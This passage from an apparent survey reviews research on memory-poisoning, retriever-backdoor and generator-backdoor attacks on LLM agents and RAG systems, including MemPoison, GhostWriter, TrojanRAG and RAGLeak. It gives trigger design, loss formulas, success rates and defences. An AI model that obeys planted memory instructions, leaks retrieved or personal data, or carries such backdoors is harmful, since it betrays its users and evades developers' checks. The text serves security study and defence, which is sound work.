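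On average, the agents stored 98.2 percent of the malicious records, and the attack succeeded 76.8 percent of the time. MINJA makes its own assumption, that all users share one memory, and *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes MINJA's tests as largely idealised too. Still, an attacker who can use a natural trigger doesn't have to find a way to insert it into the user's query. *MemVenom* (2026) avoids this problem differently, by placing the trigger in what a web agent observes.

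### Who can write to the memory?

Chen and colleagues answer the objection about database access more fully by arguing that a third party may host the memory, or that the agent may use an unverified source such as Wikipedia. This argument fits the question-answering agent, whose documents come from Wikipedia, much better than it fits a car's driving record or a hospital's query log. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls such attacker models "impractical", because direct access to the memory or the agent would require the user's credentials.

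Later work suggests that write access is easier to get than that. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four channels through which hostile content can enter an agent's memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports planting memories through the ordinary web interfaces of ChatGPT and Claude, without privileged access, in 24 of 25 cases on each. These cases were chosen from attacks that had already worked in earlier tests, so the true success rate is probably lower.

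If an attacker writes directly to the database, the system can defend itself by ignoring every entry that lacks a valid signature. *MemLineage* (2026) includes an AgentPoison-style attack only as a sanity check, since any working signature scheme blocks it. Signatures alone offer less protection when the agent itself writes the poisoned entry after reading hostile text.

That indirect route has a drawback for AgentPoison because many agents summarise or paraphrase what they store. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that this can change the exact tokens a trigger depends on.

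## Triggers that must survive summarising: MemPoison

In agents that summarise what they store, a language model selects information from a finished conversation and rewords it. A retriever can compare a trigger with a query only if the trigger survives in the summary.

### From conversation to stored fact

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. A language model reads the latest exchange, along with a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before it, and extracts the facts that seem worth keeping. If a user mentions being vegetarian while asking for dinner ideas, the model may store only that the user is vegetarian. The system then looks up the ten most similar memories, and the model chooses whether to add the new fact, update an old memory with it, delete a memory it contradicts, or change nothing.

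LangMem, the memory component of the LangChain toolkit, works similarly. In an example from LangChain's documentation, a user's remark about liking dark mode becomes a third-person note of that preference. Developers can adjust how much the system extracts. LangChain's *Long-term Memory in LLM Applications* warns that extracting too much makes later searches less precise, while extracting too little means the agent fails to recall things.

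*A-MEM* (2025) introduced a third system, A-Mem, which stores linked notes instead of short facts. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a model in the released version writes keywords, tags and a line of context for each note, and can revise them for neighbouring notes. The agent later retrieves the note's text along with these additions, so more of the original wording may survive than in Mem0.

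### How summarising breaks a trigger

In *MemPoison*, Hongtao Wang and colleagues identify three ways in which this process defeats older attacks:

- The model drops the trigger. A phrase unrelated to the rest of the message looks like noise, so only the payload reaches the memory.
- The model separates the trigger from the payload. Many systems store one fact per entry, and a triggered query may then retrieve an entry that contains the trigger and nothing harmful.
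- The model rewords the trigger. Even a small change can spoil the match between the stored text and a later query.

To measure the damage, Wang and colleagues retested AgentPoison and MINJA, which uses something like a patient number as its trigger. They built a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent, and gave each a memory of 2,000 ordinary entries. By default, the attacker sent one message to plant one entry.

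| Attack | Plain storage | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 43–72% | 6–31% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 11–26% | 1–3% | 3–14% |
| MemPoison | 92–99% | 89–90% | 77–83% | 91–95% |

*End-to-end success on triggered queries in the MemPoison tests; ranges cover the three agents.*

LangMem and Mem0 almost completely stopped AgentPoison, but only because summarising happened to filter out odd phrases, and harmful claims still got through. When Wang and colleagues sent the same payload without a trigger, the three memory systems stored it in 87 to 100 percent of attempts.

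The paper doesn't count how often each kind of failure occurred, but the storage rates offer some evidence. On Mem0, AgentPoison's trigger and payload both reached the memory in only 7 percent of attempts with the medical agent and 1 percent with the financial one, which suggests that the model mostly dropped the trigger. On LangMem, both reached the medical agent's memory in 79 percent of attempts, yet the poisoned entry never ranked first for a triggered query. Storage counts as successful even if the trigger and payload are in different entries, so separation or rewording is the more likely explanation there.

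The retest puts the older attacks under harder conditions than their own papers did. AgentPoison originally wrote up to 20 examples directly into the database. MINJA's attacker sent 10 to 15 queries about each victim, into memories with far fewer ordinary records than in the retest. Dong and colleagues found that raising the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100 cut MINJA's success on one hospital dataset from 68.9 to 31.1 percent, although it made little difference in two other settings. In the retest, MINJA's success rate for the medical agent was already only 6 percent on plain storage, which involves no summarising. The fall in AgentPoison's success from plain storage to Mem0 is therefore better evidence about summarising than any comparison between the attacks.

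### A trigger that resembles a name

MemPoison uses triggers designed to survive summarising. A summariser can reword most of a sentence about a person or company, but it tends to keep the name, because changing it would change what the sentence is about. The search for a trigger therefore favours phrases that a name-recognition model classifies as names. A language model also writes a sentence that links the trigger to the payload in meaning, so a summariser is likely to keep them together as one fact.

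Like AgentPoison, MemPoison also wants triggered texts to lie close together in the embedding space and far from ordinary ones. But where AgentPoison counts only the average distance from the clusters of ordinary entries, MemPoison penalises any cluster that comes too close. For a triggered text x, cluster centres c₁, …, c_N and a safety margin δ, the penalty is the average over j of

max(0, δ − ‖E(x) − cⱼ‖).

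In the earlier example of clusters at 0 and 10 on a line, a margin of 4 gives a text at 11 an average penalty of 1.5, because it is only 1 away from a cluster. A text at 5 has no penalty, though the text at 11 scored better on AgentPoison's measure.

The attacker needs the parameters of some embedding model, but not necessarily the victim's. Wang and colleagues tested triggers across eight embedding models, and most combinations worked well. Transfer was weaker when the target model spread texts more evenly through the embedding space, as Ben-Tov and Sharif also found for attacks on ordinary document collections.

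Across the three memory systems and three agents, MemPoison succeeded on 77 to 95 percent of triggered queries. Accuracy on clean queries stayed within four percentage points of the unattacked agent's in all nine settings, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 test queries per agent. Changing the model that answers from the memory made little difference to the success rate, which ranged from 82 to 95 percent across seven models, including 85 percent for GPT-5.4 and 88 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

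### Why three tokens beat five

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the design one at a time.

| Version of MemPoison | Trigger and payload stored | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94–98% | 91–95% |
| Trigger not tied to the payload in meaning | 49–58% | 0% |
| Trigger need not resemble a name | 82–92% | 36–68% |
| Triggered texts need not lie close together | 93–97% | 21–54% |
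| Triggered texts need not lie far from ordinary ones | 92–98% | 32–75% |

*Results on Mem0; ranges cover the three agents.*

Without the tie in meaning, the same optimised trigger never worked on Mem0, even though about half of the attempts stored both parts in the memory.

Resembling a name matters less, but still has a substantial effect. Triggers that did not resemble names still reached the memory in at least 82 percent of attempts, but the poisoned entry then ranked first for only 40 to 72 percent of triggered queries, compared with 94 to 98 percent for the complete version. In the failures that Wang and colleagues examined, the summariser had treated the trigger as a loose string of words and rewritten it to read more smoothly, for example by adding a conjunction. Triggers modelled on the names of people, places and organisations all did better than triggers that did not resemble names.

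Trigger length has a similar limit. A single-token trigger was stored reliably but rarely led to retrieval, because one token doesn't shift the embedding enough when the rest of the query varies. Three-token triggers worked best, with 95 percent success. Success fell at four and five tokens because the summariser paraphrased or shortened the longer phrases more often.

In Phantom, by contrast, retrieval kept improving as the optimised text grew to 256 tokens, because nothing rewrote the document after the attacker planted it. The best length for MemPoison probably depends on the summariser and on which phrases the search finds, so three may not be the best length in general. Some upper limit seems likely wherever a model rewrites what it stores.

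### Filters on what enters the memory

Wang and colleagues tried two defences. The first applied a perplexity filter to each entry before storage, and the second used a language model to reword both the entries and the later queries.

| Defence | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison | Clean accuracy under MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, loosest threshold | 39% | 36% | 88% | 86% |
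| Perplexity filter, strictest threshold | 0% | 4% | 40% | 71% |
| Rewording, four different models | 0% | 27–30% | 77–89% | 76–82% |

*The three middle columns show end-to-end success.*

The strict filter more than halves MemPoison's success, but it discards many legitimate entries with unusual wording, so the agent answers ordinary questions less accurately. Rewording lowers accuracy nearly as much and barely affects the attack, since a faithful rewording keeps names.

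Rewording stopped AgentPoison completely in these tests, but it had little effect on two of the three agents in AgentPoison's own experiments. The difference is probably because Chen and colleagues reworded only the queries. AgentPoison's 39 percent success under the loosest filter is higher than its success on any of the three selective memories, so these tests probably used plain storage. If so, rewording the entries changed them in roughly the way Mem0 and LangMem routinely do.

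Summarising the memory again doesn't remove the poison either. Wang and colleagues let the agent keep merging and condensing its memories during further ordinary conversations. Between the 10th and the 40th round, MemPoison's success fell from 96 to 92 percent while clean accuracy fell from 93 to 81 percent, so repeated summarising harmed the legitimate memories more than the planted one.

### When the model decides what to store

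In the tests so far, changing the agent's model affected only how questions were answered, because a separate memory system stored the information. Wang and colleagues also attacked Hermes Agent, an open-source agent that uses one model for both tasks. They presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference, opened a new session, and asked medical questions that contained the trigger.

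| Model | Success when it only answers | Stored in Hermes | Success in Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 83% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 20% | 12% |

*MemPoison's success on four models that appear in both tests.*

Claude Opus 4.6 seldom stores a poisoned memory itself, but it follows one about as readily as the other models do if something else stored it. Wang and colleagues attribute the low storage rate to stronger safety training. This is plausible because a dangerous medical recommendation is recognisable from its wording, and the model sees it in the user's message before it becomes a trusted memory. However, Claude Opus 4.6 may instead store fewer memories of any kind. Testing how often each model stores harmless preferences would help distinguish the two explanations.

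### Attacks that wait for an ordinary request

MemPoison's trigger still has to appear in a query. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a web page or email that the agent will read, or fitting it to the victim's habits, but in their main experiments they add it directly to the query. They also judge success by the agent's answer, so their results don't cover context leakage or tool misuse. Three other studies, published between June and November 2026, use no special phrase to activate the memory.

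For *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Pritam Dash and colleagues planted text in the web pages, emails and files that an agent reads, then opened a new session and asked about a related subject. In one of their six attack types, the instruction to store something takes effect only when the user gives an ordinary reply of agreement. This is a trigger of sorts, but it controls when the agent writes the memory, not when the memory affects the agent's behaviour.

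They tested Hermes and another open-source agent, OpenClaw, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. The end-to-end success rate, averaged over the attack types, is about 43 percent for Hermes and 5 percent for OpenClaw. This is the storage rate multiplied by the rate at which stored entries changed later behaviour. Hermes stores more freely and copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks up memories only when the model calls a search function.

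If Hermes puts the stored memories in the prompt anyway, MemPoison's trigger isn't needed for retrieval there, and the poisoned recommendation might also have affected medical questions without the trigger. Wang and colleagues report results only for triggered queries in their Hermes test.

GhostWriter, the attack George Torres and colleagues present in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, uses a common request as its natural trigger. The attacker sends the victim an email or calendar invitation saying, for instance, that a colleague's email address has changed. The agent stores this, and when the victim later asks it to email that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. To make retrieval more likely, a model rewrites the planted text until it is similar enough to typical emails on the chosen topic. The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim uses.

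Torres and colleagues tried 16 such scenarios on five memory systems and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents stored the payload about 98 percent of the time and acted on it about 60 percent of the time. These figures cover both leakage, such as revealing private information, and tool misuse, such as secretly copying an outsider into correspondence.

When the payload was a direct order, leaking sensitive information was the least successful goal overall. When it was a polite request or a false statement of fact, leakage worked about as well as misleading the agent or copying in an outsider. GPT-5.4-mini, asked to look for injected instructions, detected 85 percent of the orders but only 6 percent of the requests and false statements. This matches Phantom, where models resisted harm that was obvious from the wording but missed harm that depended on context.

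Torres and colleagues also built a defence, AM-Sentry, in which language models score each memory before storage and screen it again at retrieval. The strictest version cut average attack success to below 12 percent on three models and to 20 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. On A-Mem, it lowered answer quality by up to about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Torres and colleagues chose the scoring weights by intuition and did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

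*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on tool misuse. The researchers add a malicious instruction to one tool result in an agent's first task, and the agent then moves on to other tasks. Depending on the setting, the attacker wants the agent to send an email, transfer ten dollars, send a Slack message or recommend a particular hotel. None of these example goals involves leaking stored data. The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna, with instructions that another model had refined for each memory system.

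| Memory system | Instruction stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |

*MemoryDojo results when all of a run's tasks are of the same kind, such as banking.*

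Mem0 again stored the least, and before refinement its storage rate was only 60.8 percent. GhostWriter's payloads also failed to reach Mem0's memory more often than that of most other systems. Extracting facts therefore gives some protection against several kinds of attack, though less against text tuned to survive extraction. Graphiti stored the instruction every time but rarely returned it, because it retrieves short facts about how things are related instead of the original text.

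These runs began with an empty memory, which helps the attacker. Yang and colleagues also ran mixed sequences of tasks after loading about 50 earlier conversations into memory. The planted instruction then affected at most 5.3 percent of later tasks, and none on Letta. On Memora, however, it still took effect at least once in 45 percent of runs.

A distinctive trigger should help most when the memory is full, because a memory about a common topic then has many competitors. MemPoison's single entry still ranked first for more than 95 percent of triggered queries when the memory held 7,000 ordinary entries. This result can't be compared directly with MemoryDojo's, because MemoryDojo counts every later task and MemPoison counts only the triggered queries. A trigger also makes the attack harder to notice by keeping it inactive the rest of the time, whereas a user whose agent sends unrequested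 emails or payments in four tasks out of ten would soon notice.

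## Triggers trained into the retriever

In the attacks described so far, the attacker cannot change the retriever. *Phantom* can use only words that already shift a query's embedding far enough, and AgentPoison has to search for a phrase that does. An attacker who can tamper with the retriever's training can instead make it associate a trigger with a document. The trigger can then be almost any feature of a query the retriever can detect, even a broad topic or a grammatical error.

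Retrievers of this kind learn from pairs, each consisting of a question and a passage that answers it. For a question q with correct passage p, training lowers the contrastive loss

L = −log( exp(s(q, p)) / Σ exp(s(q, k)) ),

where s is the similarity score and the sum runs over p and a set of wrong passages, called negatives. The loss falls when the correct passage outscores the negatives, whatever the reason. An attacker who controls some of the pairs can therefore supply a false reason.

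### Grammatical errors as the trigger

Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, use ordinary grammatical errors as the trigger. People make these by accident, so the attacker doesn't have to put anything into their queries. Long and colleagues have no figures for search queries, but they cite averages of 13.5 mistakes per 100 words in emails and 39 in social media posts. (These counts presumably include typing errors.)

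The attacker takes genuine training pairs and inserts errors that learners of English make into both the question and its correct passage. The errors cover 27 types found in learners' essays, at roughly their natural frequencies. Each question is still paired with the right passage, so someone checking the data for wrong answers would find none, but the retriever also learns to match questions that contain errors with passages that contain errors. The attacker then plants passages with errors, on any topic.

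In their main experiments, Long and colleagues altered 20 percent of the training pairs and planted 10,000 passages in a Wikipedia collection of 21 million. That is only 0.048 percent of the collection, but it is far more than the single document Phantom plants.

With DPR as the retriever, at least one planted passage reached the top five for 8.8 to 52.2 percent of queries with errors, depending on the dataset, and for 0.3 to 1.5 percent of clean queries. On clean queries, the tampered retriever found the right passage about as often as an untampered one. These results don't include an untampered retriever on queries with errors, but a smaller test with Contriever does. In that test, planted passages reached the top five for 1.6 percent of such queries before tampering and 8.9 percent after, so most of the effect comes from the training.

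The attack also depends heavily on which negatives the victim uses, which the attacker doesn't control. Negatives can be passages that belong to other questions in the same training batch, or "hard" negatives, which a keyword search finds because they resemble the question without answering it.

| Negatives used in training | Queries with errors | Clean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Same batch only | 3.5% | 0.1% |
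| Half same batch, half hard | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Half and half, with poisoned passages left out | 50.1% | 7.2% |
| Hard only | 59.9% | 14.5% |

*Share of WebQuestions queries for which a planted passage reached the top five, in the tests by Long and colleagues.*

The loss explains the pattern. Suppose the correct passage and a single negative have equal scores, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The retriever could learn to add 2 to the score whenever the question and the passage both contain errors. If the negative has no errors, this lowers the loss to about 0.13. If the negative has errors too, both scores rise and the loss stays at 0.69. Negatives from the same batch include other poisoned passages, whereas hard negatives are mostly clean. Training on hard negatives alone makes the attack strongest, but the retriever then also returns planted passages for one clean query in seven, which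 someone would probably notice.

Long and colleagues tested two document filters, one based on the text's likelihood under GPT-2 and one based on the length of its embedding. Neither could separate the planted passages from ordinary ones. Paraphrasing the query with ChatGPT corrected the errors, which cut the top-five rate from 6.6 to 0.1 percent in a smaller test. Long and colleagues call this defence impractical because developers would have to set it up in advance and a paraphrase may change the query's meaning. The first objection seems weak, since a developer can rephrase every query without knowing the trigger, and the AgentPoison and MemPoison experiments both included rephrasing as a standard defence.

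The trigger may also be so common that it works against the attacker. If queries contain anywhere near as many mistakes as emails do, a large share of users would get irrelevant passages, and some would complain.

### A topic without a keyword

*Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) compares planting documents with tampering with the retriever directly. It uses two topics as triggers, Alzheimer's disease and nutrition. Queries about Alzheimer's usually contain its name, but queries about nutrition have no defining word, so a word list like BadRAG's would miss many of them.

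In the planting attack, the researchers had ChatGPT write a small set of passages on the topic, then added an instruction to them. In the tampering attack, the victim fine-tunes the retriever on the attacker's dataset, which pairs questions about the topic with one poisoned document.

| Topic | Collection | Planting only | Tampered retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | NFCorpus (medical) | 86% | 100% |
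| Alzheimer's | HotpotQA (general) | 61% | 99% |
| Nutrition | NFCorpus (medical) | 25% | 97% |
| Nutrition | HotpotQA (general) | 25% | 99% |

*Share of queries on the topic for which a poisoned document reached the top five, in the tests by Clop and Teglia.*

Tampering with the retriever helps most with the broad topic. The comparison slightly understates how well planting passages works, because the passages were ordinary prose and optimised text would probably have ranked higher. On unrelated queries, fine-tuning on the poisoned data improved the retriever's precision almost exactly as much as fine-tuning on clean data, so a developer checking precision would see only an improvement.

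Even when the retriever always returns the poisoned document, the generator may not follow its payload. The payload was an instruction to insert a link or advertise a meal service. With ten passages from the medical collection, the tampered retriever returned the document for every query about Alzheimer's, but Vicuna inserted the link for only 17 percent of them. Llama 3 inserted it for 95 percent.

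### TrojanRAG: many links in one retriever

Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRAG*, train several triggers into the same retriever, each linked to its own set of documents. The total loss is

L(clean queries) + L(link 1) + … + L(link n),

where each term is a contrastive loss like the one above. To keep the links from interfering, they sort them by type of question. One link sends triggered "who" questions to passages that give a particular name, another sends "where" questions to passages that give a particular country, and so on. GPT-4 writes about five false passages for each poisoned question. A language model also reduces each question and its passages to a short statement of subject, relation and object, which serves as an extra correct match in training.

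Cheng and colleagues' proof that the links can be learned independently assumes that the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), which neural network losses are not. Their plots are better evidence because they show queries with different triggers forming separate clusters. These clusters might also reveal the attack, and Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for unusual ones in the knowledge base as a defence, but they did not test this or any other defence.

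The attack assumes a lot of access, though none to the generator. The attacker trains the retriever and supplies the knowledge base, and the victim downloads both as a package. For Natural Questions, the attacker poisoned 2 percent of the training questions and added about 6,000 passages to the 5.2 million in the knowledge base.

Cheng and colleagues compared rare-token triggers, each inserted three times for an attacker who types the query, with everyday ways of phrasing a request that users might type unprompted. Across four question-answering datasets and four models, the attacker's answer appeared in 64 to 90 percent of responses with the rare tokens and 61 to 90 percent with the everyday phrases, averaging 78 percent for both. An ordinary phrase therefore works as well as an odd one once it is trained into the retriever, so the attacker has little reason to use a trigger that looks suspicious.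 Accuracy on clean questions fell by at most about six points and sometimes rose.

They also used the retriever to jailbreak models, by linking harmful requests to passages that fulfil them. When asked directly, the models gave harmful answers less than 10 percent of the time. When the models were given the retrieved passages, GPT-4 judged between 24 and 92 percent of their answers harmful, depending on the model and the trigger. Safety training therefore protected the models unevenly once the harmful material was in the context. However, this test was far from stealthy, because half of the training questions were poisoned and poisoned passages outnumbered clean ones by five to two.

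### Common words and insecure code

*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to coding assistants that look up example code. The triggers are common words such as "file" and "get", each of which occurs in 6 to 8 percent of queries. During training, the retriever learns to associate such a word with a marker in the code. The attacker then plants ten insecure snippets, each containing the marker, among about 22,000 others.

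A planted snippet reached the top five results for 37 to 51 percent of queries containing the trigger word. GPT-4o then wrote insecure code for 29 to 41 percent of these queries, compared with 17.6 percent without an attack.

That baseline is probably too low. For the word "get", an older attack still scored 26 percent even though its snippets reached the top ten for less than 1 percent of queries, so requests containing that word seem to produce more insecure code regardless of the attack. The new attack scored 34 percent in the same setting, which suggests it added about eight points rather than sixteen.

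Li, Lin and colleagues also describe their snippets as hard to detect, but one of three detectors, Activation Clustering, found 55 to 75 percent of them. They measured only how many planted snippets each detector caught, so it's unclear whether Activation Clustering would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

### An agent that writes its own queries

Many newer systems search several times before they answer, and the agent words each query itself. This ought to hinder a trigger in the user's question, because the agent would normally correct a grammatical error and may drop any word it doesn't need.

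In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) studied a system in which the trigger persists even if the agent drops it when rewording the question. This is because the software joins the user's original question to the agent's new query in each round and gives both to the retriever. They did not test systems that send only the agent's query, where the trigger would have to survive the rewording.

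The attacker publishes a tampered retriever, and the victim runs it on a clean copy of Wikipedia that the attacker knows but cannot edit. The triggers include the ordinary words "author" and "how". The researchers poisoned about 9 percent of the training examples and tested three attack goals on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B.

The first aim was to hide useful evidence by ranking irrelevant passages above it. Inserting the trigger lowered F1, a 0-to-100 measure of how well an answer's words match the correct answer, by 19 to 31 points. An extra word might confuse an agent even without a backdoor, but Xu and colleagues also tested 90 unaltered questions that happened to contain "author", and F1 was 14 to 35 points lower than with the original retriever.

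The second goal was to make the retriever return one existing article, about Pavia Cathedral, whatever the agent searched for. For at least 99.8 percent of triggered questions, the article was among the top three results in every round. In one case, the agent identified the US president's helicopter as Leonardo da Vinci, whom the article mentions. The article also appeared for about 2 percent of questions without the trigger, compared with none for the original retriever, and a careful operator might notice the increase.

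The third goal was to waste resources by making the agent search for longer. The strongest version raised the average number of searches by 78 to 88 percent, from 2.2 to 4.0 on HotpotQA, and roughly doubled the time per question. These increases would raise costs but not bring a system down, and no run came near the limit of 100 searches.

Xu and colleagues tried to repair the retriever by training it further on clean data, by deleting 30 percent of its weights and retraining, and by adding a known backdoor and then removing it. After each attempt, F1 was still 23 to 30 points lower on triggered questions than on clean ones.

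Xu and colleagues also tested seven detectors on 1,000 questions, 30 of which contained the trigger. They scored each detector by how far it was from guessing, with 50 points meaning perfect separation of triggered questions from the rest. Five of the seven scored between 38 and 47 for the evidence-hiding attack. A short extra round of training by the attacker cut those scores to between 15 and 29, with little effect on the attack. The detectors look for triggered questions, so this test doesn't show whether a developer could recognise a tampered retriever before installing it.

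### More access, fewer constraints

| Attack | Attacker controls | Planted documents | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | 20% of training pairs | 10,000 of 21 million | Grammatical errors |
| Clop and Teglia | Fine-tuning data | 1 | A topic |
| Cheng and colleagues | Retriever and knowledge base | About 6,000 of 5.2 million | Rare tokens or everyday phrases |
| Li, Lin and colleagues | Retriever | 10 of about 22,000 | Common words |
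| Xu and colleagues | Retriever | None | Common words or symbols |

*Access needed for each attack; the figures for Cheng and colleagues are for Natural Questions.*

All of these attacks work only if the victim installs the attacker's retriever or trains on the attacker's data, and none of the studies tested how easily an attacker could get a victim to do either. Developers download retrievers from public sites, but they can choose a well-known one from its original publisher. In four of the five attacks, the attacker must also plant documents.

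In return, the attacker avoids Phantom's limits. The trigger can be a word like "how", which probably moves the embedding too little to work on an untampered retriever. Planted documents don't need a long stretch of gibberish. Xu and colleagues plant no documents at all, so a document filter can't detect their attack.

None of the five studies measured context leakage or tool misuse. Clop and Teglia leave systems that can take actions for future work, and among the other studies, the closest result to a security breach is insecure code. Phantom tested both leakage and tool misuse, but with an untampered retriever. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) and *RAGLeak* (2026) study leakage but tamper with the generator.

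With a tampered retriever, a RAG system would probably leak data or misuse tools about as often as the generator follows the planted command. In Phantom's email test, the planted document was almost always retrieved, so tampering could have raised the attack's success rate very little. Tampering would help more with retrievers such as DPR, where Phantom's document often failed to reach the top five, or with triggers that Phantom cannot use.

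## Triggers trained into the language model: leaked documents and tool calls

An attacker who tampers with the generator can control what it does with retrieved passages, whereas a tampered retriever only controls which passages the generator reads. The attacker can train the generator to answer normally until a trigger appears and then reveal private material, such as the passages the system has just retrieved or personal details an agent has stored about its user. The retriever and the knowledge base can both be clean, in which case a search for poisoned documents will find nothing.

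### How a tampered model gets into a clean system

Many organisations build on a language model that someone else has fine-tuned. Often they download only an adapter, a small file of changes to merge into a well-known model. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often deploy them after only a quick check. Yuchen Chen and colleagues, who developed *RAGLeak*, note that publishers such as IBM now offer adapters specifically for RAG.

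Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways of tampering with such a download. An attacker can hide malicious code in the model's files or poison the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Malware scanners look for malicious code, so they can't detect poisoned weights, which contain no code.

The attacker can also supply poisoned training data and let the victim create the backdoor by training on it. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a less direct route, which exploits the common practice of training a small agent on recordings of a larger one at work. The researchers planted instructions in the tool results that the larger agent read, so the recordings showed it leaking user details and the small agent learned to do the same. When the small agent later read the planted text, it leaked data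 in every test on a customer-service benchmark, compared with 17 percent of the time without that training.

### Training a model to copy its passages

In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, Yuefeng Peng and colleagues trained models to repeat the retrieved passages whenever the query contains a trigger word. Each poisoned training example has some passages D, a question q and the trigger t, and its "correct" answer is the passages themselves. Fine-tuning then minimises

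−Σ log P(normal answer | D, q) − Σ log P(D | D, q ⊕ t),

where the first sum runs over the clean examples and the second over the poisoned ones.

The trigger is the only consistent difference between the two kinds of input, so the model learns to rely on it. The trigger doesn't have to shift the query's embedding, as in Phantom, or survive a summariser, as in MemPoison. Once the system is running, the attacker needs only an account to ask about a topic, add the trigger, and receive whatever the retriever found.

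Peng and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of the training data for three models and tested them with four sets of medical questions. The retriever returned three passages per question from a clean medical collection, and they counted an attack as successful if the output reproduced at least one of those passages.

| Model | MedQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 30.6% |
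| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 94.2% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 89.8% |

*Share of triggered queries on which the model copied out a retrieved passage.*

The one poor result, for Llama on PubMedQA, has no published explanation. The backdoor did worse there than a plain request, since the original Llama model, without the backdoor, leaked passages on 59 percent of the same questions when asked in the most effective way.

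An attacker gains most from a backdoor in a model that rarely follows plain requests. Peng and colleagues tried three such requests from earlier work, including Phantom's command, on models fine-tuned without the backdoor. Depending on the question set, the best of the three worked on 41 to 50 percent of queries for Llama and 53 to 65 percent for Qwen, but on at most 0.6 percent for Gemma.

The attack needs little poisoned data. With 3 percent of the data poisoned, Llama leaked on 97.6 percent of MedQA queries. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was 51 to 57 percent across four poisoning rates, and the clean model's was 53 percent, so a developer checking accuracy would see nothing wrong.

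### Paraphrasing and the cost of going unnoticed

A filter can catch copied passages by comparing the output with the documents. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a second version of Gemma on passages that GPT-4o had reworded. This version succeeded on 63.6 percent of triggered queries on average, compared with 94.1 percent for the version that copied passages.

The real gap is probably wider, because the paraphrases had to meet a lower standard. A copy counted if it contained more than 95 percent of the passage's entities (names, dates and the like), while a paraphrase needed only 61 percent. The researchers set that minimum at the average overlap in paraphrases that GPT-4 had judged to keep the key information. This is an odd choice, since many of the paraphrases GPT-4 accepted must have fallen below the average.

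They then tested two defences on MedMCQA. Telling the model not to repeat its context barely helped, lowering the attack's success rate from 97.0 to 94.6 percent for copying and from 65.4 to 63.2 percent for paraphrasing. A filter that blocked outputs with more than 95 percent overlap lowered the rate to zero for copying and 43.0 percent for paraphrasing.

The zero was bound to happen. Let o be the overlap between the output and a passage. If a leak counts as successful when o > s, and the filter blocks it when o > f, then an unblocked success requires

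s < o ≤ f.

For copying, s and f are both 0.95, so no output can qualify. For paraphrasing, s is 0.61, so outputs in the range between 0.61 and 0.95 can qualify.

The drop for paraphrasing is more informative. About a third of the successful paraphrases kept more than 95 percent of the entities, so they would have counted as copies in the other test. Paraphrases that keep enough detail to be valuable also tend to resemble the original when a filter compares the two.

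### Leaks without the trigger

The backdoor also made Gemma leak more often without the trigger. Peng and colleagues sent the three plain requests to the original model and the backdoored one. On MedMCQA, the success rates rose from 1.0 to 19.4 percent, from 0.2 to 16.0 percent and from 0.4 to 18.0 percent. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the rise, since the cleanly fine-tuned Gemma leaked on at most 0.6 percent of queries.

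They suspect that the poisoned examples strengthen the model's general tendency to repeat its context. This is plausible because the training loss rewards copying when the trigger is present and normal answers to normal questions, but no training example shows the model how to respond when a user asks for the retrieved passages without the trigger.

This side effect makes the backdoor easier to detect than its performance on ordinary questions suggests. Someone who sent a few hundred standard leak requests to both the downloaded model and the original would notice the difference without knowing the trigger. The difference would be harder to notice on Llama or Qwen, which often comply with such requests even without the backdoor. The published comparison covers only Gemma. The side effect also lets other attackers exploit the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

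Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a related imprecision in models trained to output a fixed phrase when the input contains a trigger. Part of the trigger was often enough. In a small model with 270 million parameters, just one of the five trigger tokens worked about half the time, though Phi-4-mini was less easily triggered.

### RAGLeak: disguising the output

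RAGLeak tries to avoid the trade-off between leaking documents accurately and going unnoticed. The trigger is a single emoji added to the query. When it appears, the model outputs the retrieved passages in a disguised form, which the attacker later turns back into readable text.

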